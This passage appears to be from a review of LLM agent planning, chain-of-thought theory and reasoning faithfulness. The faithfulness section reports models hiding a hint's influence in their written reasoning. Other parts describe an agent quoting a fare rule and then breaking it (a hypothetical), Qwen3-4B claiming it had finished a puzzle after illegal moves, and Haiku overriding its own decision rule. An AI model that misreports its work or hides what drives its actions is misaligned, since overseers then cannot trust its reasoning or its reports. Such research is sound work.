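Q(s, a) + 1.4 · √(ln N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)),

where Q is the action's average score so far, N(s) counts visits to the state and N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the action. Suppose that after eight visits one action has an average of 0.6 from seven tries and another has 0.5 from a single try. Their totals are 1.31 and 1.93, so the next simulation explores the second. The bonus keeps the search from settling on an early favourite.

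With FLARE, Llama 3.1 8B beat GPT-4o choosing one step at a time in five of six comparisons and came within 0.1 points in the sixth. FLARE takes more computation, though. One real action can require up to 48 simulated moves, and the small model used about 21,000 tokens per question. Removing the limit on proposed actions raised this to 61,000 tokens for about the same accuracy, and removing the memory that reuses the scores of similar paths raised it to 34,000.

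The FLARE paper also reports results on 200 tasks in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. ReAct succeeded on 61.3%, a tree search that committed to its whole plan on 73.5%, and FLARE on 77.8%. But a model trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4%, less than one task behind FLARE. The paper describes such training as planning done in advance and stored in the model's parameters. That description is reasonable, but it also means an agent can get much the same benefit without building a tree when it acts.

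Search also depends on a reliable score. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports typical gains of 10–40% over greedy generation in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final result. Without such a check, a thorough search may just find the plans that the scorer overrates most.

### Whether reasoning models look ahead

The default model in these experiments was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model without reasoning training. A reasoning model can compare several futures in its chain-of-thought before it acts, so its action need not be greedy. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) offers some evidence of this, finding that OpenAI's o1 often returned to earlier points while solving a mathematics problem. A model may not need to write out the comparison. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes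 a small model that reasons without words. It dropped its tentative answer in 32% of cases, which improved its accuracy. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that small trained models carried information about correct branches they did not choose.

A model that backtracks only occasionally can miss solutions that a systematic search would find. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) considers a tree of depth d in which only some of the endpoints are solutions. A systematic search is certain to find one, but the success rate of a model that wanders falls exponentially with d, much as p^H falls with the number of steps H. The two can look equally capable on shallow problems.

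In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) held a four-in-a-row tournament between 27 models. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4 × 9 grid, and the first to line up four wins. To measure how far ahead the models looked, the researchers took the 14 whose full reasoning they could read and turned the text into trees of the moves and replies each model considered. The trees reached an average depth of 1.8 moves, while earlier research estimated 4 to 6 for human players.

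The team then tried to predict each move from the tree. For every model they fitted, a formula that scored only the position right after each candidate move predicted moves better than one that carried values back from deeper positions. When only one of the two formulas predicted the move correctly, it was the shallow one about 70% of the time. The team also deleted passages from three models' reasoning and had the models choose again. Deleting the passages about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the discussion of that move and its immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and restoring the deeper analysis made almost no further difference.

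So the reasoning did influence the moves, but the deep lookahead in it had little effect. Models that considered more candidate moves won more often, but looking further ahead made no clear difference once Chen and colleagues controlled for the number of candidates. This is fairly strong evidence that the models choose moves short-sightedly, but it covers only one game and leaves out closed models such as GPT-5, which return only summaries of their reasoning. The shallow formula also counts open rows of two and three, so it already captures threats that matter a move or two later. And ignoring deep predictions may be sensible if they are often wrong, as the team suggests.

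### Predicting what an action will do

Outside board games, an agent often does not know the rules that determine what happens next. Some developers therefore use a language model as a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to an action. One such system, WebDreamer, raised the success rate of a GPT-4o web agent from 26% to 37%. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) investigates where gains like this come from.

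In one experiment, a classical planning program identified the best of four possible actions for each of 1,590 decisions from ALFWorld. The agent read a note about each action before choosing. Accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points in three open models when the notes gave the true result of each action, but changed by at most 1.2 points when they gave the model's own prediction. In one case, an agent already standing at a garbage can predicted that it would arrive there and find the CD it needed. This prediction made the useless move score higher than picking up the CD.

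The predictions did help over whole games. Qwen3.8-27B's success rate rose from 81% to 90%, about the same as when it was given the true results, even though two-thirds of the target objects it imagined and went to find were not there. Notes listing only what the agent had seen earlier produced two-thirds of the gain. Chen and Chen conclude that predicting mostly reminds an agent of what it already knows when it has to choose. Their models were fairly small, and larger ones may predict better. The finding still bears on FLARE, which simulated with the true rules, so some of its advantage probably comes from information that an agent on a live website would not have.

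Even an accurate simulator does not guarantee better choices. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave agents a copy of their environment where they could try actions before taking them. GPT-5's success rate at crossing a frozen lake without falling in rose from 77% to 89%, but its success rate over four kinds of task rose only from 47% to 48%. Six of the nine models did worse on average. Some agents rarely used the simulator, while others kept replanning without making progress, and requiring them to simulate before acting lowered success further. In FLARE, by contrast, ordinary software decides when to simulate and how to combine the results, which may be a large part of why its lookahead helps.

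Training could improve how agents plan. In *Dyna-Mind*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) built search trees from real interactions, used a language model to rewrite each tree as one chain of reasoning, and trained agents to produce such chains without running the search. In a second stage, the agent saw the actual results of its planned actions and corrected its predictions. The researchers developed this training because DeepSeek-R1 simulated a box-pushing puzzle well but did much worse in ALFWorld, both at predicting outcomes and at completing the task. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to predict how environments respond. In 129 samples of its reasoning, it wrote "Wait!" 1,347 times when rechecking predictions. The claim that agents cannot plan by reasoning is therefore too strong as a general rule. It fits prompted agents better than trained ones, and it is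 hard to tell from outside how well it fits the strongest closed models.

### Actions the agent cannot take back

A short-sighted choice does more harm when the agent cannot undo it. In programming it usually can, which may help explain how agents finish long software tasks even if they do not look far ahead. But *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action limits every later correction, so the harm extends to the rest of the run. FLARE commits to one action at a time, but this does not help if that action is irreversible and the simulation was wrong.

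Agents can also commit too early in their reasoning. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) uses "premature commitment" for cases where an agent settles early on one interpretation and so rules out a useful revision. For example, an airline agent might decide at the start which of two bookings the customer means and interpret every later message on that assumption. To detect this, the researchers run the same task several times and compare the model's internal activity at a given step. Close agreement between runs suggests that the model has settled, though it does not show whether the model would have revised its interpretation in any single run.

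One remedy is the least-commitment principle from classical planning, which is to delay a decision until the constraints require it. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) applies this to programming. The system uses the problem description to work out what evidence the agent will need. The agent can gather information freely, but the system blocks a committing action until the agent has the evidence for it. However, this intervention can disrupt a run that would have succeeded. *DeepRewind* (2026) instead lets research agents commit but records which later claims and plans depend on each commitment. If new evidence contradicts a commitment, the agent can withdraw just those claims and plans. Reversing a payment is much harder than withdrawing a claim, so this approach is harder to apply to agents that act outside their own research.

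## What chain-of-thought makes possible and where it stops working

Long arithmetic and looking ahead both take many steps that build on one another. Chain-of-thought gives a model room for these steps, and theorists can say fairly precisely how much. Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens at once, and each token can draw on the ones before it. The layers run one after another, and their number is fixed. A model with 100 layers therefore has 100 stages in which to produce its next token, whether the question is ten words long or ten thousand.

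Suppose five cups stand in a row with a coin under the first. Someone swaps cups 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 5. A model that writes down the coin's position after each swap (3, 5, 2) only has to combine the last position with the next swap. A model that answers at once must combine all the swaps inside its layers. It could merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the results in the same way, so 1,000 swaps would take about ten rounds. But longer lists need more rounds, and the model has a fixed number of layers. Theorists have proved that, under standard assumptions, a transformer answering at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input gets. Tracking swaps of five objects is widely believed to lie outside this class.

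Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of steps it may write.

| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can then solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ | Whether a string has more 1s than 0s |
| About log n | At most slightly more | None known |
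| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do | Tracking the swaps |
| About n² | Some problems that need a search | Whether one-way streets connect two places |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time | Systems of linear equations |

The table follows from a pair of bounds:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

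CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens before answering, where n is the length of the input. It includes every problem that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps, and excludes any that needs much more than t(n) cells of memory. The proof of the first result assumes an idealised form of attention (the mechanism by which tokens draw on earlier ones) and a slight change to the usual architecture.

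Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result in a different way in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They showed that T written steps are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates, because the model can compute one gate per step and write down its output. The model then reads that output as input, so the computation of the next gate starts from the first layer. Dots hold no intermediate results, which also explains why a row of them did not help in the experiment by Wei and colleagues.

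Li and colleagues then trained small transformers on rearrangements of five objects. Models with chain-of-thought solved the task well, while accuracy without it mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five positions. To test whether the chain helped only by supplying more information during training, they trained a third group to predict the same intermediate arrangements without being able to read them back as input. This group did worse than the one with chain-of-thought, which is good evidence that the benefit comes from reusing written results.

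A short chain may still not be enough. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) considers questions that apply a function repeatedly, such as looking up a person's birthplace and then the country it is in. If the function covers n items, a single layer with H attention heads, embedding dimension d and precision p needs at least on the order of √(n/(Hdp)) written steps. If n grows a hundredfold, this minimum grows tenfold. The theorem covers only one layer, so it does not give the minimum for a full-sized model.

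### What training finds

These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but training on a limited number of examples may produce other parameters that fit those examples equally well. Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each input length, so they did not test for this.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do without chain-of-thought against the behaviour of trained models. Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy. An "easy" prediction is often based on a transformer that a theorist designed by hand, which training may never produce. For example, several theories class parity (whether a string contains an even number of 1s) as easy, but the small transformers in the study could not fit even their training examples for it.

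Chain-of-thought has the same gap. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied when a model that has learned to write correct chains for short problems will also do so for longer ones. They assumed an idealised learner that picks a simple rule fitting every short example. They proved that, with a fixed vocabulary and the standard ways of marking a token's position, success on longer inputs is guaranteed only for problems in TC⁰. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the very problems, such as tracking swaps, that chain-of-thought was supposed to make solvable.

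Copying arbitrary text and finding the latest of several similar entries cause the trouble. Suppose a chain records the state of a lamp as "on, off, on". To find out whether the lamp is on now, the model has to pick out the last entry, and a method learned on short records may fail on long ones. Kraus and colleagues instead had the chain record changes, such as "off to on". If the lamp was off at first, it is on now whenever more entries turn it on than off, so the model only has to compare two counts, which transformers learn more easily. They also attached a unique marker, a "signpost", to every item so that the model could refer to it directly. They proved that with both remedies and a supply of markers that grows with the problem, chain-of-thought can extend to longer cases of anything a computer can compute.

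To check this, they trained models of 25 million parameters on sequences of up to 30 items and tested them on sequences of up to 60. On parity, an ordinary chain failed beyond the training length, while a chain that recorded changes worked at twice that length. On rearrangements of five objects, signposts alone let the model handle sequences about 1.7 times the training length, and adding change records improved performance further. These results come from the three best training runs, so they show what a good format allows more than what training usually produces. Adding signposts to the prompt also generally helped three existing models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, especially on longer problems.

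Another way to avoid the difficulty is to let software do the retrieval. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports training state-space models, which are an alternative to transformers and have a fixed-size memory, to call a search tool while evaluating networks of logical operations. The models then solved networks of 1,000 nodes.

### A limit at twenty or thirty steps?

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured the point at which unaided reasoning breaks down. They gave twelve models puzzles in which a sequence of allowed moves must turn one arrangement into another. Accuracy fell below 50% when the shortest solution had between 19 and 31 moves, depending on the model. GPT-4o, for example, solved 78% of puzzles that needed ten moves and 34% of those that needed thirty. On the main puzzle set, models with tools such as a program interpreter reached 76–94% accuracy, compared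 with 17–42% for chain-of-thought alone.

To explain the decline, they propose that the error rate rises along the chain:

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L,

where d is the position in the chain, ε₀ is the starting error rate, and γ/L is the increase per step. With the values they use for GPT-4o, the rate starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. The chance of a flawless chain then drops to one half after about 22 steps. At a constant 2%, it would take about 35.

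Guo and colleagues attribute the rise in errors to attention, which spreads more thinly as the chain grows, and argue that the architecture imposes a limit. In support, they report that further training on chains of the best length improved accuracy by only 0.9 points. But their attention measurements account for only about 11% of the increase in errors. Puzzles with longer solutions also require the model both to track more states and to search far more possible sequences. In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, GPT-5 kept its total correct for far longer than twenty or thirty steps, so that range cannot be a general limit on tracking a state. The comparison with tools is the more useful result, since an agent can often use a program for exact bookkeeping.

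### Familiar problems in unfamiliar forms

Researchers had suspected for some time that models learn procedures that work only near their training examples. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. When they trained a smaller model on worked multiplications, it did well on the sizes in its training data and failed on larger ones. Its correct answers tended to involve partial calculations that appeared in that data, which suggested that it was combining memorized steps. In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024), GPT-4 and Gemini Pro scored zero on tasks that combine several simple procedures, even with chain-of-thought prompts.

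Planning research produced similar findings with Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a required order. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found that showing models worked solutions helped only when the examples closely resembled the test problem. The benefit faded as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. PlanBench, a set of planning tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, includes a version of Blocksworld that replaces the names of the actions with unrelated words but keeps the logic. Models without reasoning training almost never solved it. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did far better, but it still solved only 52.8% of the renamed problems, compared with 97.8% of the ordinary ones.

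Models showed the same sensitivity in school mathematics. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned GSM8K problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. Accuracy varied between versions of the same problem, and adding an irrelevant remark lowered it by as much as 65%. When a problem about picking kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, some models subtracted five from the total.

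In all these tests, the researchers could only guess at what the commercial models had seen in training. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on simple transformations of letter strings. The models reasoned well on problems like those in training, but accuracy fell sharply when the combination of transformations, the length or the prompt format was new. They conclude that chain-of-thought reproduces patterns from the training data. This is convincing for their models, but less so for large ones. Altabaa and colleagues found that large pretrained models behave differently from small transformers trained from scratch, so a failure in one kind is weak evidence about the other.

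### Sliding tiles

The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a three-by-three frame. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. No starting position needs more than 31 moves. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave 50 of these puzzles to four models and did not let them run code. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% on the first attempt when its prompt included worked examples of a simple search. When the prompt gave only the rules, it solved 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one puzzle under any prompt and usually failed by making an illegal move.

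The researchers then let the models retry up to three times from the last valid position. In one version, they also told the models what had gone wrong and how long the shortest solution was. GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose to 68%. The puzzles it solved took an average of 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens each, which is a lot for a problem that a short search program solves easily.

In a final test, software listed the legal moves, the model picked one, and the software applied it and asked again. This prevented illegal moves, but no model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run. Schepanowski and Ling see this as a failure of planning, which is partly fair, but the test was also harsh. Each call showed only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, so the model could not see which other positions it had already visited, and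 revisiting any position ended the run. A model that planned a whole solution at every call would have succeeded only if its successive plans agreed. The result is a reason for caution about scaffolds that ask for one move at a time and discard the plan behind it.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known test of this kind came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems whose size they could increase without changing the rules, and chose four puzzles:

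- The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks.
- Checker Jumping swaps two rows of n checkers along a single line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
- Blocks World is the same stacking puzzle as Blocksworld.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning training. Each model made 25 attempts at every puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked the moves.

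On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the thinking models did clearly better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks, or 255 moves. Near that point, the thinking models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put a correct algorithm in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

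Critics objected within days. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, made three main points. First, a full Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks, at about ten tokens per move, does not fit into 64,000 tokens, and models sometimes stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to avoid a long list. Second, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Third, when Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges having run only a few trials.

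The objection about River Crossing was right, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from the revised paper. They note that the models they tested had mostly collapsed by three pairs, a puzzle with an 11-move solution. The objection about length is weaker. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before they would have run out of tokens. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. A model that had deliberately cut its answer short would leave an incomplete list, not an illegal move near the start. To rule out chance, they repeated the test with DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, and the collapse came slightly earlier.

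*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model, attempted the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks, which takes at least 127 moves. At move 23 it put a large disk on a smaller one. It continued until move 63, when its output stated that all the disks had reached the target peg.

The disagreement over code is about what the test should measure. Shojaee and colleagues reasonably ruled out code because they wanted to study reasoning, and a program for the Tower of Hanoi is probably in the training data. But an agent with access to a computer can write and run that program, so its inability to list 255 moves by hand matters little as long as it recognises that it should do so.

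Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To test whether answer length caused the failures, they asked for only a few moves at a time and continued from the resulting position. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working in turns did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving back and forth endlessly. This suggests that answer length alone did not cause the collapse.

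River Crossing gave the opposite result. When the team used only solvable cases, Gemini solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-person boat, which takes about 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of crossings are legal. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen had argued, because a long solution may only repeat a simple pattern, while a short one may be hard to find when almost every move leads to a dead end.

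The original test and the reruns support a narrower claim than Apple's title suggests. Reasoning models of 2025 could write a procedure as a program without being able to carry out its steps themselves for long. The experiments don't show that eight disks is a permanent limit, and MAKER solved 20 disks later that year with the help of its scaffold.

### Easy steps in long chains

*LongCoT* (Motwani, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark with a more varied set of 2,500 problems from chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short question and an answer that a program can check, but solving it takes a network of dependent steps that fills tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A leading model can do each step in isolation, but when the benchmark was released in spring 2026, the best reported score was 9.8%, by GPT 5.2. Gemini 3 Pro scored 6.1%.

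Both models have since had successors, so the scores describe early 2026. Low scores also do not necessarily mean that the models did badly on individual steps. If a problem had 1,000 steps and the model could not repair mistakes, a success rate of 9.8% would correspond to an accuracy of about 99.8% per step. Poor planning, such as following the wrong branch of the network, could also lower the overall score, which does not distinguish planning errors from errors in individual steps. The scores do show that models can handle every part of a problem and still usually fail to solve it.

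### Proofs of open conjectures

The strong claim that chain-of-thought only replays familiar patterns is wrong for current models, unless "pattern" is broad enough to include original mathematics. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours and produced a computer-checked proof, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*. The agents could not have copied that proof from the training data.

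An agent that can prove theorems may still fail to follow a procedure reliably. To prove a theorem, it only has to find one valid proof. It can try thousands of approaches, drop the ones that fail and choose a route that suits its abilities, and a proof checker rejects any attempt with a faulty step. When it follows a procedure, such as sorting out a long list of bookings, it has to get every list right, including lists longer than any in training, and often nothing checks the result.

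In other mathematical work that autumn, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, roughly 9%. That is a remarkable result for open research problems, though the model may have failed on the other 91%. It also made a sign error that a patient student could have caught, and OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 resulting manuscripts because of it a day after their release, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*.

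The theory is consistent with both the successes and the failures of chain-of-thought. Writing out steps lets a transformer carry out long serial computations, and training teaches it to do this on many problems, including some new ones. But training selects chains that lead to right answers on the training problems. Many different procedures can produce those answers and then give different results when a list is longer or the names are unfamiliar, and the text of a successful chain does not show which procedure the model has learned.

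## When the written reasoning does not determine the action

Suppose the customer who wants to fly a day later holds a basic economy ticket. The agent correctly writes that the policy forbids changing such tickets, then calls the update tool and charges the card anyway. A reviewer who read only the reasoning before the tool call would find no error.

A language model can write a rule in its reasoning and then make a tool call that breaks it, because the written rule makes some tool calls more likely and others less likely but does not block any of them. Researchers call a chain-of-thought faithful if the written steps are what produced the answer. Whether a chain is faithful is a separate question from whether its steps or its answer are correct. Nobody can yet read a model's full internal computation, so researchers test faithfulness by changing the question or the written reasoning and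 seeing how the answer responds.

### Planting a hint

One test adds a misleading hint to the question:

1. The model answers a question normally.
2. The researchers ask again, with a hint that points to another answer, such as a remark that an expert favours option C.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch.
4. A judge, usually another language model, checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

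The score is the share of switches to the hinted answer that the reasoning attributes to the hint. *CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong hints, on questions the model otherwise gets right. Its questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that models followed such cues without mentioning them. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues applied it to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*.

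Young repeated the test on 12 openly available reasoning models, with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The low rates of 2025 are therefore not typical of all reasoning models. However, the rates depend on the judge. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

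A low score shows that the reasoning left something out, but the written steps may still have had an effect. The omission matters for robustness because a developer cannot protect an agent against a change in a factor its reasoning never mentions. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were correct 75% of the time. A model could score about 75% by copying the hints, even if it could not do the arithmetic reliably. Similarly, an airline agent might write a careful comparison of fares but always choose the first flight in the list. It would look reliable until the search tool sorted its results differently.

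*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning also occurs on standard benchmarks, without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and justifies each with a different argument. Reasoning models were more faithful, but not entirely so.

### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Another test changes the reasoning but not the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 100 chains per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tests. They cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer. In a separate test, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. One problem stated that 30% of a population own a television and 24%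 of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in the reasoning to 20%, the model calculated 6% and chose a wrong option.

In that problem the written number clearly affected the answer, but the effect of written reasoning varied widely across tests. Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of easier science questions. The model already got 96% of the easiest set right without reasoning, so the chain could add little. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answer less often than the 13-billion-parameter model's. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can more often answer without relying on the written reasoning.

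These tests can mislead if the chain ends with a line such as "The answer is 7.2%". According to *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models with 3 to 32 billion parameters tend to follow that line instead of working out the answer from the steps above it. A researcher who corrupts a middle step but leaves the last line intact might wrongly conclude that the step had no effect.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) located the point in a chain of thought after which the answer no longer changes. In gpt-oss-20b, corrupting the text before this point disrupted the answer far more than corrupting the text after it. In the later text, the model often questioned or rechecked its answer, but these passages had little or no influence on the result. A line such as "let me double-check the fare" near the end of an agent's reasoning is therefore weak evidence of a real check.

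Reasoning can also make an answer worse. *Broken Chains* (2026) limited how many tokens four leading models could use on AIME mathematics problems. Gemini got 67% right with no reasoning and 17% when its reasoning was cut short. Grok still got 83% right with a tenth of the usual tokens, so the damage depends on the model. A developer who caps an agent's reasoning to save money should test the agent under that cap.

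### Knowing the right choice and making another

The more direct question for agents is whether they do what their own reasoning supports. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a bandit task, in which an agent repeatedly presses one of several buttons. Each button gives a random reward around a fixed average that the agent does not know. A standard algorithm scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus for having been tried rarely, much like the bonus in FLARE's search. An untried button gets an infinite score.

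The researchers had Gemma2 27B, a model without reasoning training, write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and then choose. In 87% of cases, its calculation identified the right button. When the calculation was correct, the model still chose the right button only 21% of the time. In 58% of those cases (the paper's introduction gives 64%), it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried. In one example, the model wrote that the untried buttons had infinite scores and that it would explore them later. It then named green, with a score of 1.47, as the highest and pressed it.

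Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the 2B and 9B versions of the model on their own reasoning, rewarding them for good results. After training, both versions earned rewards closer to those of the best possible play. With ten buttons, the 2B version tried about 40% of them before training and about 52% afterward. The researchers conclude that training narrowed the gap between knowing and doing. That is plausible, but the 87% and 21% figures come from the untrained 27B model, so they don't measure how much the gap narrowed.

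In the button example, the agent's action matched its stated conclusion, but the conclusion contradicted its calculation. Wang (2026, *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*) studied poker agents and measured the step from reasoning to conclusion separately from the step from conclusion to action. Agents had to state a decision on a marked line before acting. Their action differed from the stated decision in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Wang instead used a simple program to extract the decision from ordinary prose, the apparent mismatch for Haiku and Flash-Lite was 22–26%, mostly because the program picked out the wrong phrase.

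The step from reasoning to conclusion was less reliable. In another run, the agents wrote down their estimated chance of winning, the share of the pot they would have to pay to stay in, and a rule for comparing the two. The rule was to raise if the first number exceeded the second by more than 0.05. In one hand, Haiku estimated the numbers as 0.42 and 0.167 and restated the rule correctly, but it called instead of raising, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

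Haiku contradicted its own rule in this way in about 11% of decisions, compared with 3% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Of Haiku's contradictions, 99.5% were in the cautious direction, which suggests a habit of hedging more than an inability to compare two numbers. In a further test, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut contradictions from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. The rule simplifies poker, so overriding it is not always bad play, but an airline's policy leaves less room for judgement. In the flight change, an agent is probably more likely to quote the rule and then talk itself into an exception than to decide to refuse and charge the card anyway.

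Agents also fail to call tools that they know they need. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) measured how often a model correctly judged that it needed a tool but acted wrongly, then subtracted how often it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that always required a tool, the difference was 42.6 percentage points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 2.0 for its reasoning version. This is good evidence that reasoning helps models act on what they know. However, the difference can also be near zero when both kinds of mismatch are frequent, so it does not show that the reasoning version acts without error.

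### When the reasoning has to do the work

The best objection to these findings is that many come from tasks the model could have done without writing out its reasoning. When a task has too many dependent steps to do at once, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested this on agents that had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. A background program occasionally switched a file's lock and reported which file had changed, but not whether it was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from the history. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with about 2% with reasoning.

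The researchers then took 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning within each pair. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 cases. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning affected the action in at most two pairs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) likewise found that actions in simple grid worlds followed reasoning copied from other decisions.

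This is strong evidence that reasoning can control an action, though the models are small and the environment is simple. It also means a mistake in the reasoning can lead to a forbidden action, and correcting the facts may not prevent it. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about locks in the finished reasoning, the agent's move changed in just one pair. On a set of saved histories, the agent without reasoning committed violations in 49% of attempts. Giving it an accurate table of the locks reduced this to 32%, while its own reasoning reduced it to 6%. The agent apparently needed the reasoning to connect the state of the locks with what it was allowed to do.

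How far this reply extends depends on how much a model can do without writing. Researchers estimate this by making the model answer immediately, without chain-of-thought, and finding its 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take on problems the model solves half the time. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics problems and found that the horizon was doubling about every nine months across models. He used a model to estimate the human times.

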